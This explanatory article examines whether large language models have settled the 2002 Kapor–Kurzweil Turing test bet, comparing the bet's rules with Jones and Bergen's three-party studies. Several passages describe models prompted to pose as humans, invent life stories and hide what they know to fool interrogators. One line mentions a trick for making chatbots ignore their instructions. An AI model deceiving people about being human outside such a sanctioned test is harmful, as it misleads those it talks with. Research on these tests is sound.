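# Have large language models already settled the Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test bet?

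## The bet, and the claim that it is already over

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test, a person chats by text with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the human. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to write replies, have not settled the bet. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took one LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for the human 73% of the time. But they ran a different test from the one the bet prescribes, in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours. Their result does not establish whether a current model could pass the bet's test, so it is a mistake to conclude from it that Kurzweil has already won.

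### The parties and the stake

Kapor founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Kurzweil is an inventor and writer known for forecasting that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, lists their bet on its Long Bets site with a term of 2002 to 2029. According to *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which sets out the rules, they meant it to be the first long-term bet the foundation would administer.

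Kapor is formally the predictor and Kurzweil the challenger, so the prediction is a negative one. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) states: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Neither man keeps the winnings, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kurzweil's own website published the rules and both men's essays on 9 April 2002. *Wired* magazine carried the bet in its May issue, where *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) introduced Long Bets as a project of Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly and gave the stake as $10,000. Long Bets only takes wagers at even odds, so each side probably put up $10,000, though *Wired* does not state this. The organisers invest the stakes for the life of a bet and keep half of the growth to cover their costs. When a bet's period ends,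 they ask the two bettors whether they agree on the outcome and adjudicate only if they do not, so newspapers and research groups have no part in the decision, however good their evidence.

### Turing's test and Turing's forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in a 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that people could check, and he started from a party game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to pass for her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) restates his criterion as whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with the machine as with the man.

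Researchers today mostly drop the man and the woman from Turing's game and ask the interrogator to tell a machine from a person. In a three-party test, which keeps Turing's layout, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and picks the human. An interrogator who cannot tell them apart will pick the machine about half the time, so 50% is the natural benchmark. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. This test is easier to run, but 50% is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because people may lean towards one answer whoever they are talking to. To interpret the machine's score, a researcher also has to know how often the same people judge real humans to be human.

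Turing's paper also contains a forecast, which causes much of the confusion about "passing". He expected that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish this forecast, a guess about the state of computing at the end of the century, from the criterion. A machine can meet the forecast by fooling interrogators only 30% of the time, so they can still identify it correctly more than twice as often as they get it wrong. A machine that interrogators could not distinguish from a person in a three-party test would fool them 50% of the time.

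The forecast's bar is low enough that LLMs cleared it some time ago. In 2023 Jannai and colleagues published results from an online two-party game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or one of several LLMs playing a character. Wellyanto and colleagues report that when the partner was a bot, players identified it correctly in 60% of games. The chats lasted two minutes rather than five, but on the 70% figure alone the bots had passed two years before anyone tested GPT-4.5.

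Turing did not specify how long the interrogation should last or how skilled the interrogator should be for the test itself. Kapor and Kurzweil note this in the terms of their bet and wrote their rules to supply the missing details.

### Why each man expected to win

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) accepted that a computer might one day get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy*, since both depend on retained facts. He thought open conversation was different because the judge may bring up anything in human experience and ask the candidate to connect one part of it with another. Humans have bodies and know what things look, smell and feel like. Emotion, which he considered at least as basic as cognition, shapes what a person is able to think. A computer has none of this, he argued, so it "cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing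 it".

Kapor's most specific argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Kurzweil expected machines to gain much of their knowledge from scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly by experience, with book learning added on top, and that nobody has ever written down most of what they know about physical and emotional life. If so, a machine could read a great many books and still lack the knowledge a judge would test for. Kapor also cited the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs meant to match specialists in all kinds of fields, as a warning. Investors poured money into them, but the boom collapsed when the programs proved brittle outside narrow domains.

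Kurzweil divided the problem into hardware and software. For the hardware, he multiplied one hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and by 200 operations per connection per second. That gives about 20 million billion operations per second, which he considered a conservatively high estimate of the brain's capacity, and he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. He based this forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself grows. The software, which he admitted was the harder part, would come from reverse-engineering the brain. By his count, scientists had already done this for two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he thought they would understand the brain's principles of operation in well under thirty years. Engineers would then build a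 machine on those principles and educate it, in part by having it read all human literature and the web.

Kurzweil (2002) conceded several points in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*. He agreed that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but saw no reason why engineers could not reproduce the biology behind it. He expected machines to have bodies too, real or virtual. He shared Kapor's low opinion of expert systems and expected future AI to work by pattern recognition. He called the point about experience Kapor's most compelling, and answered that machines would learn from dealing with people directly and from observing human interaction over the web. He added that a machine has to invent a life story, and that people find a false history harder to defend than a true one. He concluded that a machine that passed a valid test would have to surpass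 ordinary human intelligence, and wrote that this was what he was "betting on".

LLMs fit neither essay very well, because training on text is closer to the book learning that Kapor dismissed than to the brain scanning that Kurzweil had in mind. This doesn't affect the bet, whose definition of a computer covers any nonbiological intelligence, however it works. The difficulty of the test does matter, because both men were arguing about a demanding one. Kapor imagined a clever judge trying to expose the machine, and Kurzweil claimed that no set of tricks could get a machine through "a properly designed Turing test". A machine that fooled casual questioners in a few minutes of conversation would therefore not refute Kapor's argument, and it would do little to support Kurzweil's.

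### From "an AI passed" to "Kurzweil won"

The headlines of the past two years leave out such conditions. In 2025 the science news site Live Science reported the Jones and Bergen result as *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test*, adding "scientists say". An essay in Scientific American, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, says GPT-4.5 "decisively" passed the Turing test that year. When the study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2026, Rao (2026) covered it for the magazine *The Week* under the unqualified headline *AI has passed the Turing test*. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones drew a more practical lesson, warning that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is a human.

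These are statements about a Turing test. People infer from headlines like these that Kurzweil has won the bet, but it is hard to find a named person making that claim in a dated source. An article about Kurzweil in the Greek newspaper To Vima comes fairly close, though it describes 2029 as still approaching and his prediction as on course.

The bet is about whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Headlines saying that a computer has now passed don't by themselves settle it, because they use "the Turing test" for whatever test the researchers ran, while the bet uses it for a specific procedure set out in several pages of detailed terms. The one-sentence prediction that people usually quote doesn't show this difference.

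An April 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, shows how easily people mistake Turing's prediction for his criterion. One reader did not want to say that AI had passed until it had done so under much stricter conditions, and mentioned picking out the human in two questions on the researchers' public demo. Another replied with Turing's forecast, which specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning, and called this the original Turing test. The first reader thanked the second for "the original definition" and agreed that AI had passed ("I guess it has!"), but said the stricter version was still more useful for judging when AI has reached general human ability, a distinction on which the bet depends.

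Critics have contested even the smaller claim, so anyone who cites the headlines to declare the bet over is relying on a disputed premise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, wrote that the study had set the bar artificially low and that fooling many people some of the time "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours". He called the declarations of victory premature. He also thinks the test measures human gullibility, so a stricter pass would not have impressed him much. William Rapaport (2026), a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, sorts opinion into those who think LLMs have passed and show intelligence, those who think they have passed without being intelligent, and those who deny that they have passed.

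### The precedent of Eugene Goostman

A similar claim had been made in June 2014, when the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had become the first machine to pass the Turing test. Its programmers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its odd English and gaps in knowledge. It convinced 33% of the judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The organisers counted that as a pass because it was over 30%, a threshold they took from Turing's forecast.

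The Daily Dot, an online news site, asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000. It wrote that events had proved Kurzweil right about a machine passing, but its answer on the money was "not yet". Kurzweil rejected the result within days, although it favoured him. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported his response on 11 June. He posted a transcript of a chat with Goostman to show how poor its replies were, and he pointed to the rules that he and Kapor had agreed. He maintained that, with the right rules, the test was still a proper measure of human-level intelligence. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he also expected a long run of dubious claims that computers had passed, and notes that Goostman's test was not the one in the bet.

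Nine years after his rejection, Fortune (2023) still reported that Goostman had first passed the test in 2014, and that ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA had passed it since. Passes had therefore been reported at least twice before GPT-4.5 existed, without ending the bet.

GPT-4.5 is a far better conversationalist than Goostman, and 73% in a three-party test is a far stronger result than 33%. But Kurzweil objected partly to the kind of test, and he has repeated that objection since. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in September 2022, he misremembered Turing's five minutes as fifteen, and said he did not think fifteen would be enough. When the American radio programme Science Friday interviewed him about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he still expected a machine to pass in about five years. Both interviews predate the GPT-4.5 study, so they do not show what he thinks of it.

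Forecasters still treat the bet as open. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is specifically about whether an AI will pass the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. With 524 participants, the estimated probability of a pass has stood at 85%, and Metaculus does not plan to resolve the question until 1 January 2030.

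## What the rules require before Kurzweil can win

Kurzweil drafted the rules of the bet in consultation with Kapor. He recalled in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test* (2014) that they talked for months before they agreed, and had trouble defining even "machine" and "human". The final rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test*, describe a far longer and more formal event than the five-minute games in the recent studies.

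### From the committee to the interviews

The test cannot take place until a committee of three is formed. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, fill two of the seats and choose the third member together. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone it considers able to represent a "middle ground" position. If one or both bettors are unavailable, the foundation must do its best to fill their seats with people who share their views, so the bet can continue without them.

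The committee writes detailed procedures covering what equipment to use, what to tell the judges, foils and computer, and how to verify that the test is honest. Its main duty is to prevent cheating. It has to follow Turing's 1950 description as best it can on anything the rules do not cover.

Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a session. Whoever calls it selects or provides the one computer for that session. Since the bet admits any nonbiological intelligence, this can be a machine that its developer has never released. It may simulate neurons but may not contain living ones. No human may be part of it either, so nobody can help it answer.

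The committee then picks three judges and three foils, the humans who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges should not know the foils, either personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, using text messages like those of 2001 instant-messaging programs. The judges vote after these 24 hours of interviews, which completes one trial. A session has at least three trials, so it takes at least 72 hours of interviews, and the computer is interviewed for at least 18 of them.

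### How the votes decide a trial

The computer must pass two tests for Kurzweil to win. Each of the three judges says whether each of the four candidates is a human or a machine, and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes the Human Determination Test if at least two judges take it for a human. It passes the Rank Order Test if its median rank, the middle of its three ranks, is equal to or higher than that of at least two of the three foils.

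In an invented trial, Judges 1 and 3 call the computer a human, and Judge 2 calls it a machine.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer passes the Human Determination Test by two votes to one. It also passes the Rank Order Test, because its median rank of 3 ties Foil B's and beats Foil C's, and a tie counts. Judge 2 correctly identified the computer and ranked it last, but one judge cannot prevent it from passing.

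In another invented trial all three judges call the computer a human, and it still fails.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median rank of 2 beats only Foil C's. Judge 1's votes are consistent, because a judge who believes that all four candidates are people still has to put one of them last. The ranking therefore protects Kapor against generous judges. A judge who calls every candidate human gives the computer a vote in the Human Determination Test but cannot rank everyone at the top.

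If each judge uses each rank once, the computer passes the Rank Order Test whenever two of the three judges place it in their top two, however they rank the foils. Those two rankings give it a median of at least 3. A foil needs two 4s for a median of 4, and the judges have only three 4s to give, so no more than one foil can have that median. The computer therefore equals or beats at least two foils, which is enough to pass.

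The computer cannot pass if no judge places it in the top two. Each of the three judges gives two low ranks, 1 and 2, so there are six in all, and the computer would receive three of them. Two foils would need four low ranks between them to finish level with the computer or below it, but only three remain. If just one judge places the computer in the top two, the result can depend on how the judges rank the foils.

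If the judges cannot tell the computer from a person and rank the four candidates at random, at least two judges will place it in their top two in half of all trials, and it will pass. It will also pass in another sixteenth of trials, when only one judge ranks it that high. So a perfect imitation of a human would pass the Rank Order Test only 56% of the time. The test is fairly lenient, since the computer doesn't have to seem more human than most of the foils, but with so few judges luck plays a large part.

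### What people get wrong about the rules

The judges don't have to be experts, though many people assume they do. The committee appoints three human judges "using its best judgment", and could choose AI researchers or people who have never used a chatbot. One commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a play-money prediction market that refers traders to the bet for possible test criteria, took a "high quality" test to mean AI experts as judges and people with science doctorates as foils, but the bet requires neither.

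The rules don't exclude naive judges, which is a weakness because both men's essays assume a capable judge. When Kurzweil dismissed the Eugene Goostman result, he complained that it is easy to fool naive judges in five minutes. The bet's two-hour interviews solve only the problem of time. Kapor's representative would presumably object to naive judges but could not veto them.

The rules also allow candidates to lie. Neither the computer nor the foils have to tell the truth about their histories or anything else, so a machine may invent a childhood. Another commenter on Manifold thought that Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the rules, because nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test demands. That is a prediction about developers' choices, and a single willing developer would be enough to prove it wrong, since whoever calls a session supplies the computer.

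The rules define "Human" strictly, excluding anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, whether through an implant or through "the use of an external computer". This applies to judges, foils and committee members alike. A judge could not ask a chatbot to assess a candidate's replies, and a foil could not use one to draft answers. It is less clear how far the exclusion extends beyond the test itself. Read very literally, it might disqualify people who rely on AI in their daily work, and the committee could struggle to find eligible people by 2029.

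Kurzweil has until the end of 2029, although Kapor's prediction begins "By 2029", which could mean before that year starts.

### What the rules leave open

The most serious gap is that the rules don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass. A session has at least three trials, but both pass conditions refer to a single set of votes. On a literal reading, one successful trial might win the bet. Kapor's side could reply that there would then be little point in requiring three, and that the computer should pass most or all of them. One commenter on Manifold suspected that the committee might want more data than the votes of three judges.

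The committee's choice could make the bet easy or very hard for the same machine, without changing the 2002 text. A machine that judges cannot tell from a person has a 56% chance of passing each trial. If the trials are independent, in a session of three it would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two, and an 18% chance of passing all three.

Those figures rest on an assumption about whether the committee tells the judges how many candidates are machines, which is another gap in the rules. If judges know there is exactly one, they will probably call their lowest-ranked candidate the machine. The Human Determination Test then adds nothing, because a computer that two judges rank last has already failed the Rank Order Test. If judges don't know, a suspicious judge may call several candidates machines and a trusting one may call none, so the result depends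 more on the judges' temperament. The committee could withhold the number, but anyone who has read the published rules knows that the candidates are three human foils and one computer.

Kapor and Kurzweil also did not specify whether the same judges and foils should serve in every trial. If so, the judges would start the next trial having already spent eight hours with the same four candidates. The rules permit fictional histories without exception, so a computer may play any character. Kurzweil argued in 2014 that presenting Goostman as a 13-year-old with imperfect English in effect restricted the conversation. A committee that shared his objection would have to add its own limit on characters.

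The committee has to resolve any deadlock by procedures it writes itself. A majority vote would be the obvious method for three people, but they would have to agree to adopt it, and the rules provide no fallback if they cannot.

### How the bet can end

Kurzweil can win before 2029, because he or any other committee member can call an early session by paying for it or raising the money. The foundation can refuse to hold more than two sessions before the final one if it considers the administrative burden too great. Early sessions favour Kurzweil, because a pass would win him the bet, while a failure would cost him only the expense of the session. Kapor wins only if no computer has passed by the end of 2029.

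The rules provide for a final session in 2029. Whoever calls it does not have to fund it, but Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify who does.

They can change the rules by agreement, and if either man is unavailable the committee can do so. Any change needs one of four grounds:

- the rules are inconsistent with one another;
- they are inconsistent with Turing's intention of determining human-level intelligence in a machine;
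- they are unfair;
- they are infeasible to carry out.

The strict definition of "Human" might one day require the last of these. The ground about Turing's intention could lead to a more interesting dispute if judges recognised a machine because it knew too much or reasoned too well. A commenter on Manifold recalled a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet by claiming victory over an AI that was not "dumb enough". The commenter rejected this, arguing that Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely. The commenter's argument is stronger, because under the rules the computer is meant to respond in as human a way as possible, and a machine has not done so if its brilliance reveals that it is a machine.

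The bet could also end without any test, because the foundation adjudicates only if the bettors disagree or one of them has died. The general rules of Long Bets have no separate procedure for conceding early, but *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* reports that the fund manager Ted Seides did so in May 2017, when the investor Warren Buffett was about to win their bet. Buffett had bet in 2008 that an S&P 500 index would outperform hedge funds. Kapor could also concede if a machine convinced him, and one trader on Manifold considered a concession the most likely way for the bet to end early.

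So far neither man appears to have conceded, and there is no public record of a test session. The bet's page lists no winner. The Long Now Foundation would be expected to announce one, since Long Bets promises public discussion of every outcome. Its *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013), for example, published the foundation's judgments on three bets.

Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* are waiting for such an announcement and put Kurzweil's chances at 60%, well below the 85% on Metaculus. According to the market's description, no Turing test other than the foundation's will affect the decision. That is right if the bettors disagree and the foundation follows the terms. If the bettors agree, they can consider any evidence they like, including a study that doesn't follow their rules.

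## What the Jones and Bergen studies did and found

The evidence people most often cite against Kapor comes from Jones and Bergen, who began with two-party tests. The first was a public online game, described in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). They tried several prompts, which are written instructions for how a model should behave. With the best one, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. Jones and Bergen then ran a controlled experiment in which 500 paid participants each played one five-minute round. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67%, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). The final version of that paper (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a run with undergraduates, who judged the newer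 GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time and real people 71%.

A three-party test is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and cannot simply call everyone human. Earlier models did badly in such tests. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) cite one study in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time, and a very small one in which they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

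### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen released their own three-party results as a preprint in March 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), published in *PNAS* in May 2026, adds a longer experiment and is now the version to rely on.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as a witness, the hidden person being questioned. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI, and had five minutes in total for both. Messages were limited to 300 characters. When the time ran out, or earlier if they felt ready, interrogators had to pick the witness they thought was human and could not answer "both" or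 "neither".

Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, with eight messages in each conversation, so a typical interrogator decided based on about four replies from each witness.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two different prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions that human participants received, a description of the game's interface and some recent news. The persona prompt added that the model should play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose these models and this persona after trying seven models and five prompts, so the results show how well a strong combination can do. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, with only the basic prompt, and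 ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

The main measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
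| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The undergraduates were better at spotting every AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on things they shared with the human witness, such as campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human, over a fellow student, in more than two-thirds of games.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. A model could meet this criterion because the interrogators were not paying attention and guessed, so they included ELIZA as a check. If everyone had guessed, ELIZA would also have won about half its games. It won only 23%, so the interrogators could recognise a poor imitation.

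Rahimov and colleagues consider the check poor, since people who mistake ELIZA for a human in almost a quarter of games do not seem to be careful interrogators. Some were probably inattentive, but others had reasons for choosing ELIZA. Jones and Bergen quote one who wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Random guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it could make a weak model look better than it is, but it could not have lifted GPT-4.5 to 73%.

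A small number of games can also help a model meet the criterion. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which is not significantly below 50%, but the same percentage over enough games would have been. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups, so meeting the criterion did not depend on the small number of games.

### How to read the 73%

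Press reports often treated the figure as the share of people who were fooled. TechRadar's *ChatGPT crosses a new AI threshold by beating the Turing test* reported that nearly three-quarters of people in the study believed the AI was human, and The Decoder's headline was *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*.

But the interrogators chose between GPT-4.5 and a real person rather than judging GPT-4.5 separately, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games (73%). Random guessing would give 50%, so that is the baseline for comparison. This is also why 73% is more impressive than GPT-4o's 77% in the two-party test. There, interrogators could call both the machine and real people human, and they called real people human almost as often as they did GPT-4o.

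Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and the real witnesses, the rate would have been about 50%, so they were noticing some difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what humans and AIs are like, and that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a human better than many humans did. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

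Rahimov and colleagues, discussing one of the earlier two-party studies, argued that a machine should never outperform humans and that a score above 50% means the experiment was flawed. That goes too far, because if both witnesses were real people, interrogators might well prefer one of them most of the time. But a win rate that depends on people's expectations can change when those expectations do, and Jones and Bergen accept that results could shift quickly as people get used to AI.

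### The 15-minute replication

To find out whether interrogators needed more time, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 people from Prolific. The participants played 396 games, each lasting a full 15 minutes because they could not end it early. The median conversation grew from eight messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the persona prompt to GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Even with three times as long to decide, interrogators could not reliably pick the human over either LLM.

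The fall from 73% to 59% could be due to the extra ten minutes, the change of model, or both. Jones and Bergen had selected the persona prompt for its results with earlier models, and it may work less well with GPT-5.

LLaMa offers a better comparison because it was tested in both versions. Its overall win rate was 56% each time, but the five-minute figure includes the undergraduates, who were harder to fool and were not in the longer experiment. Among Prolific participants alone, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. These falls are consistent with longer conversations helping interrogators, but given the number of games, they are small enough to be due to chance.

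The other evidence on length is mixed. In the five-minute experiments, interrogators who took longer were better at detecting LLaMa and worse at detecting ELIZA. In the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

### What the interrogators asked

Most interrogators made small talk. In 61% of the five-minute games they asked about the witness's day or personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

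Kapor expected questions about human experience to expose a machine, but in these games they were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Jones and Bergen point out that LLMs learn from a great deal of text about such things as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so these answers may be easy to imitate. In their 2024 experiment, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, though they faced older models in a two-party test. The result from these games is some evidence against Kapor's argument, but only for brief questioning. He thought a machine would be unable to handle questions about how one part of a person's experience connects with another, and four short messages leave little room to ask them.

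Interrogators were right most often when they said something bizarre or tried a familiar trick for getting a chatbot to ignore its instructions, but few did either. It is unclear whether these approaches caused the better results, since the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway.

Interrogators mostly explained their verdicts by pointing to the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation, and some cited only a feeling. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness to be human was that it did not know something an AI would know, so a model has to hide much of what it knows to pass. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a human would make, and that he didn't think this was the sort of intelligence Turing had in mind.

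### Coached models and untrained interrogators

Marcus objected that GPT-4.5 did well only because the researchers coached it to play a character. He grouped it with programs such as ELIZA and Eugene Goostman that exploit people's readiness to see intelligence in human mannerisms. He credited the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that details in the paper made it less convincing.

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, and without it neither LLM passed among the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions. ELIZA runs on rules that a person wrote, and an LLM with no prompt at all would fail simply because it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way by default, without a special prompt. These are good answers to the charge that such coaching disqualifies the result, at least if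 the question is what a machine can do when people set it up well.

Jones and Bergen concede that the gap between the prompts matters. The basic prompt told the models what the test was and what they had to achieve, but they mostly failed to work out how to achieve it. Bergen said the models have the ability to seem human but "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

Jones and Bergen's answer to the objection that the models relied on tricks is less persuasive. They argue that tricks alone cannot win a three-party test, because the model has to seem more human than the real person beside it. But in a short chat, a trick might be enough. Slang and a casual tone can make a witness seem human straight away, while an ordinary person who answers politely may sound more like a chatbot. A shy character also has an excuse for saying little, which gives the interrogator less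 to go on. The 15-minute games make it less likely that tricks explain the results, since GPT-5 and LLaMa kept up the same character for much longer, but they do not rule it out.

Marcus went further and wrote that ChatGPT without the persona "gets beaten by ELIZA". This is true only of GPT-4o, which won 27 of 125 games while ELIZA won 31 of 133. The difference is about two percentage points and far from statistically significant. GPT-4.5, the model in the headlines, did better than ELIZA in both groups even with the basic prompt, although neither lead was significant on its own. GPT-4o's poor score is also weak evidence of how it would have done with a persona, since it had one when it scored 77% in the two-party test. Still, it is striking that a modern LLM with a plain description of the task did no better than a program from the 1960s.

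Marcus had also objected to the short chats and the untrained interrogators. He was responding to the preprint, which had only the five-minute games, so the longer experiment addresses part of his objection. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about LLMs, or who used chatbots more often, were no better at identifying the human. In their first two-party study, by contrast, both knowledge and practice were associated with greater accuracy. But familiarity with chatbots is not training in how to unmask one, and participants did not learn after each round whether they had been right. Jones and Bergen accept that experts in AI or psychology might do better, and that tests lasting hours might be more exacting.

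The interrogators also had little incentive to try hard, since they earned no bonus for a correct answer. Rahimov and colleagues ran a small test with such a bonus. Each tester chatted for five minutes with a person and a model side by side, and both the tester and the person earned extra money if the tester correctly identified which was which. When the model was prompted to act human, testers were right in 22 of 31 games. But the model was Llama 3.2 1B, about one four-hundredth the size of the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used, so the result cannot show whether better-motivated interrogators would have identified GPT-4.5.

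## Checking the studies against the rules

Jones and Bergen were not trying to settle the bet. They ran what they regard as the standard version of Turing's test, and they cite the bet's rules among many possible variations.

| | The bet's rules | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A committee of three, with a seat for each side | Jones and Bergen | Jones and Bergen |
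| Judges | Three people picked by the committee | 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific | 205 people from Prolific |
| Humans per machine | Three | One | One |
| Time per candidate | Two hours | Up to 5 minutes, shared between two witnesses | 15 minutes, shared between two witnesses |
| Message limit | None stated | 300 characters | 300 characters |
| Verdict | "Human" or "machine" for each of four candidates | Which of two witnesses is the human | Which of two witnesses is the human |
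| Ranking | From 1 to 4 | None | None |
| Pass mark | At least two judges call it human, and its median rank equals or beats that of two foils | Win rate not significantly below 50% | Win rate not significantly below 50% |
| Verdicts on the top model | Three per trial, at least nine per session | 254 | 150 |

The biggest difference is time. The bet gives each candidate a two-hour interview, eight times as long as the longer games, in which interrogators divided 15 minutes between two witnesses. Each witness therefore got about seven and a half minutes of attention, a sixteenth of the bet's two hours. The median 15-minute conversation had 22 messages. At that pace a two-hour interview would have about 175, and probably more, because the judge would have only one chat to follow. The judge would have time to return to a story an hour later and check whether the details still match.

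The choice of judges matters too. In *Has AI Succeeded*, Rapaport (2026) explains some of the disagreement about whether LLMs have passed by distinguishing two kinds of test, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms. In "friendly conversation", an ordinary person chats with the machine and does not notice, or does not care, that it isn't human. In "aggressive probing", an AI expert looks for the features that the machine lacks. The Jones and Bergen games involved a lot of small talk and were closer to the friendly kind. Kapor was thinking of the aggressive kind. The rules don't guarantee such a test, but his side will have a say in choosing the judges.

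The committee will also have a say in choosing the foils. In the studies, the AI competed against whichever participant the software had paired with the interrogator. A committee could look for people unusually good at coming across as human in writing. Jones and Bergen argue that people vary in this ability, so a model that beats most undergraduates might not beat three well-chosen foils.

The studies are stronger than the bet in sample size. Interrogators gave 254 verdicts on GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for its success. A session of three trials under the bet's rules produces only nine verdicts on the computer, and these aren't all independent if the same judges serve throughout.

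### Why the 73% does not carry over

The 73% figure comes from forced choices between two witnesses. The bet has no equivalent, because its judges give four separate verdicts and a ranking. In the studies, a machine that judges could not tell from the foils at all would win about half its games, which counts as a pass.

Suppose the bet's judges know that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, and each independently picks one at random. Each judge then calls the computer human 75% of the time. All three do so in 27 of every 64 trials, and exactly two do so in another 27. The computer therefore passes the Human Determination Test in 54 of every 64 trials, or 84%.

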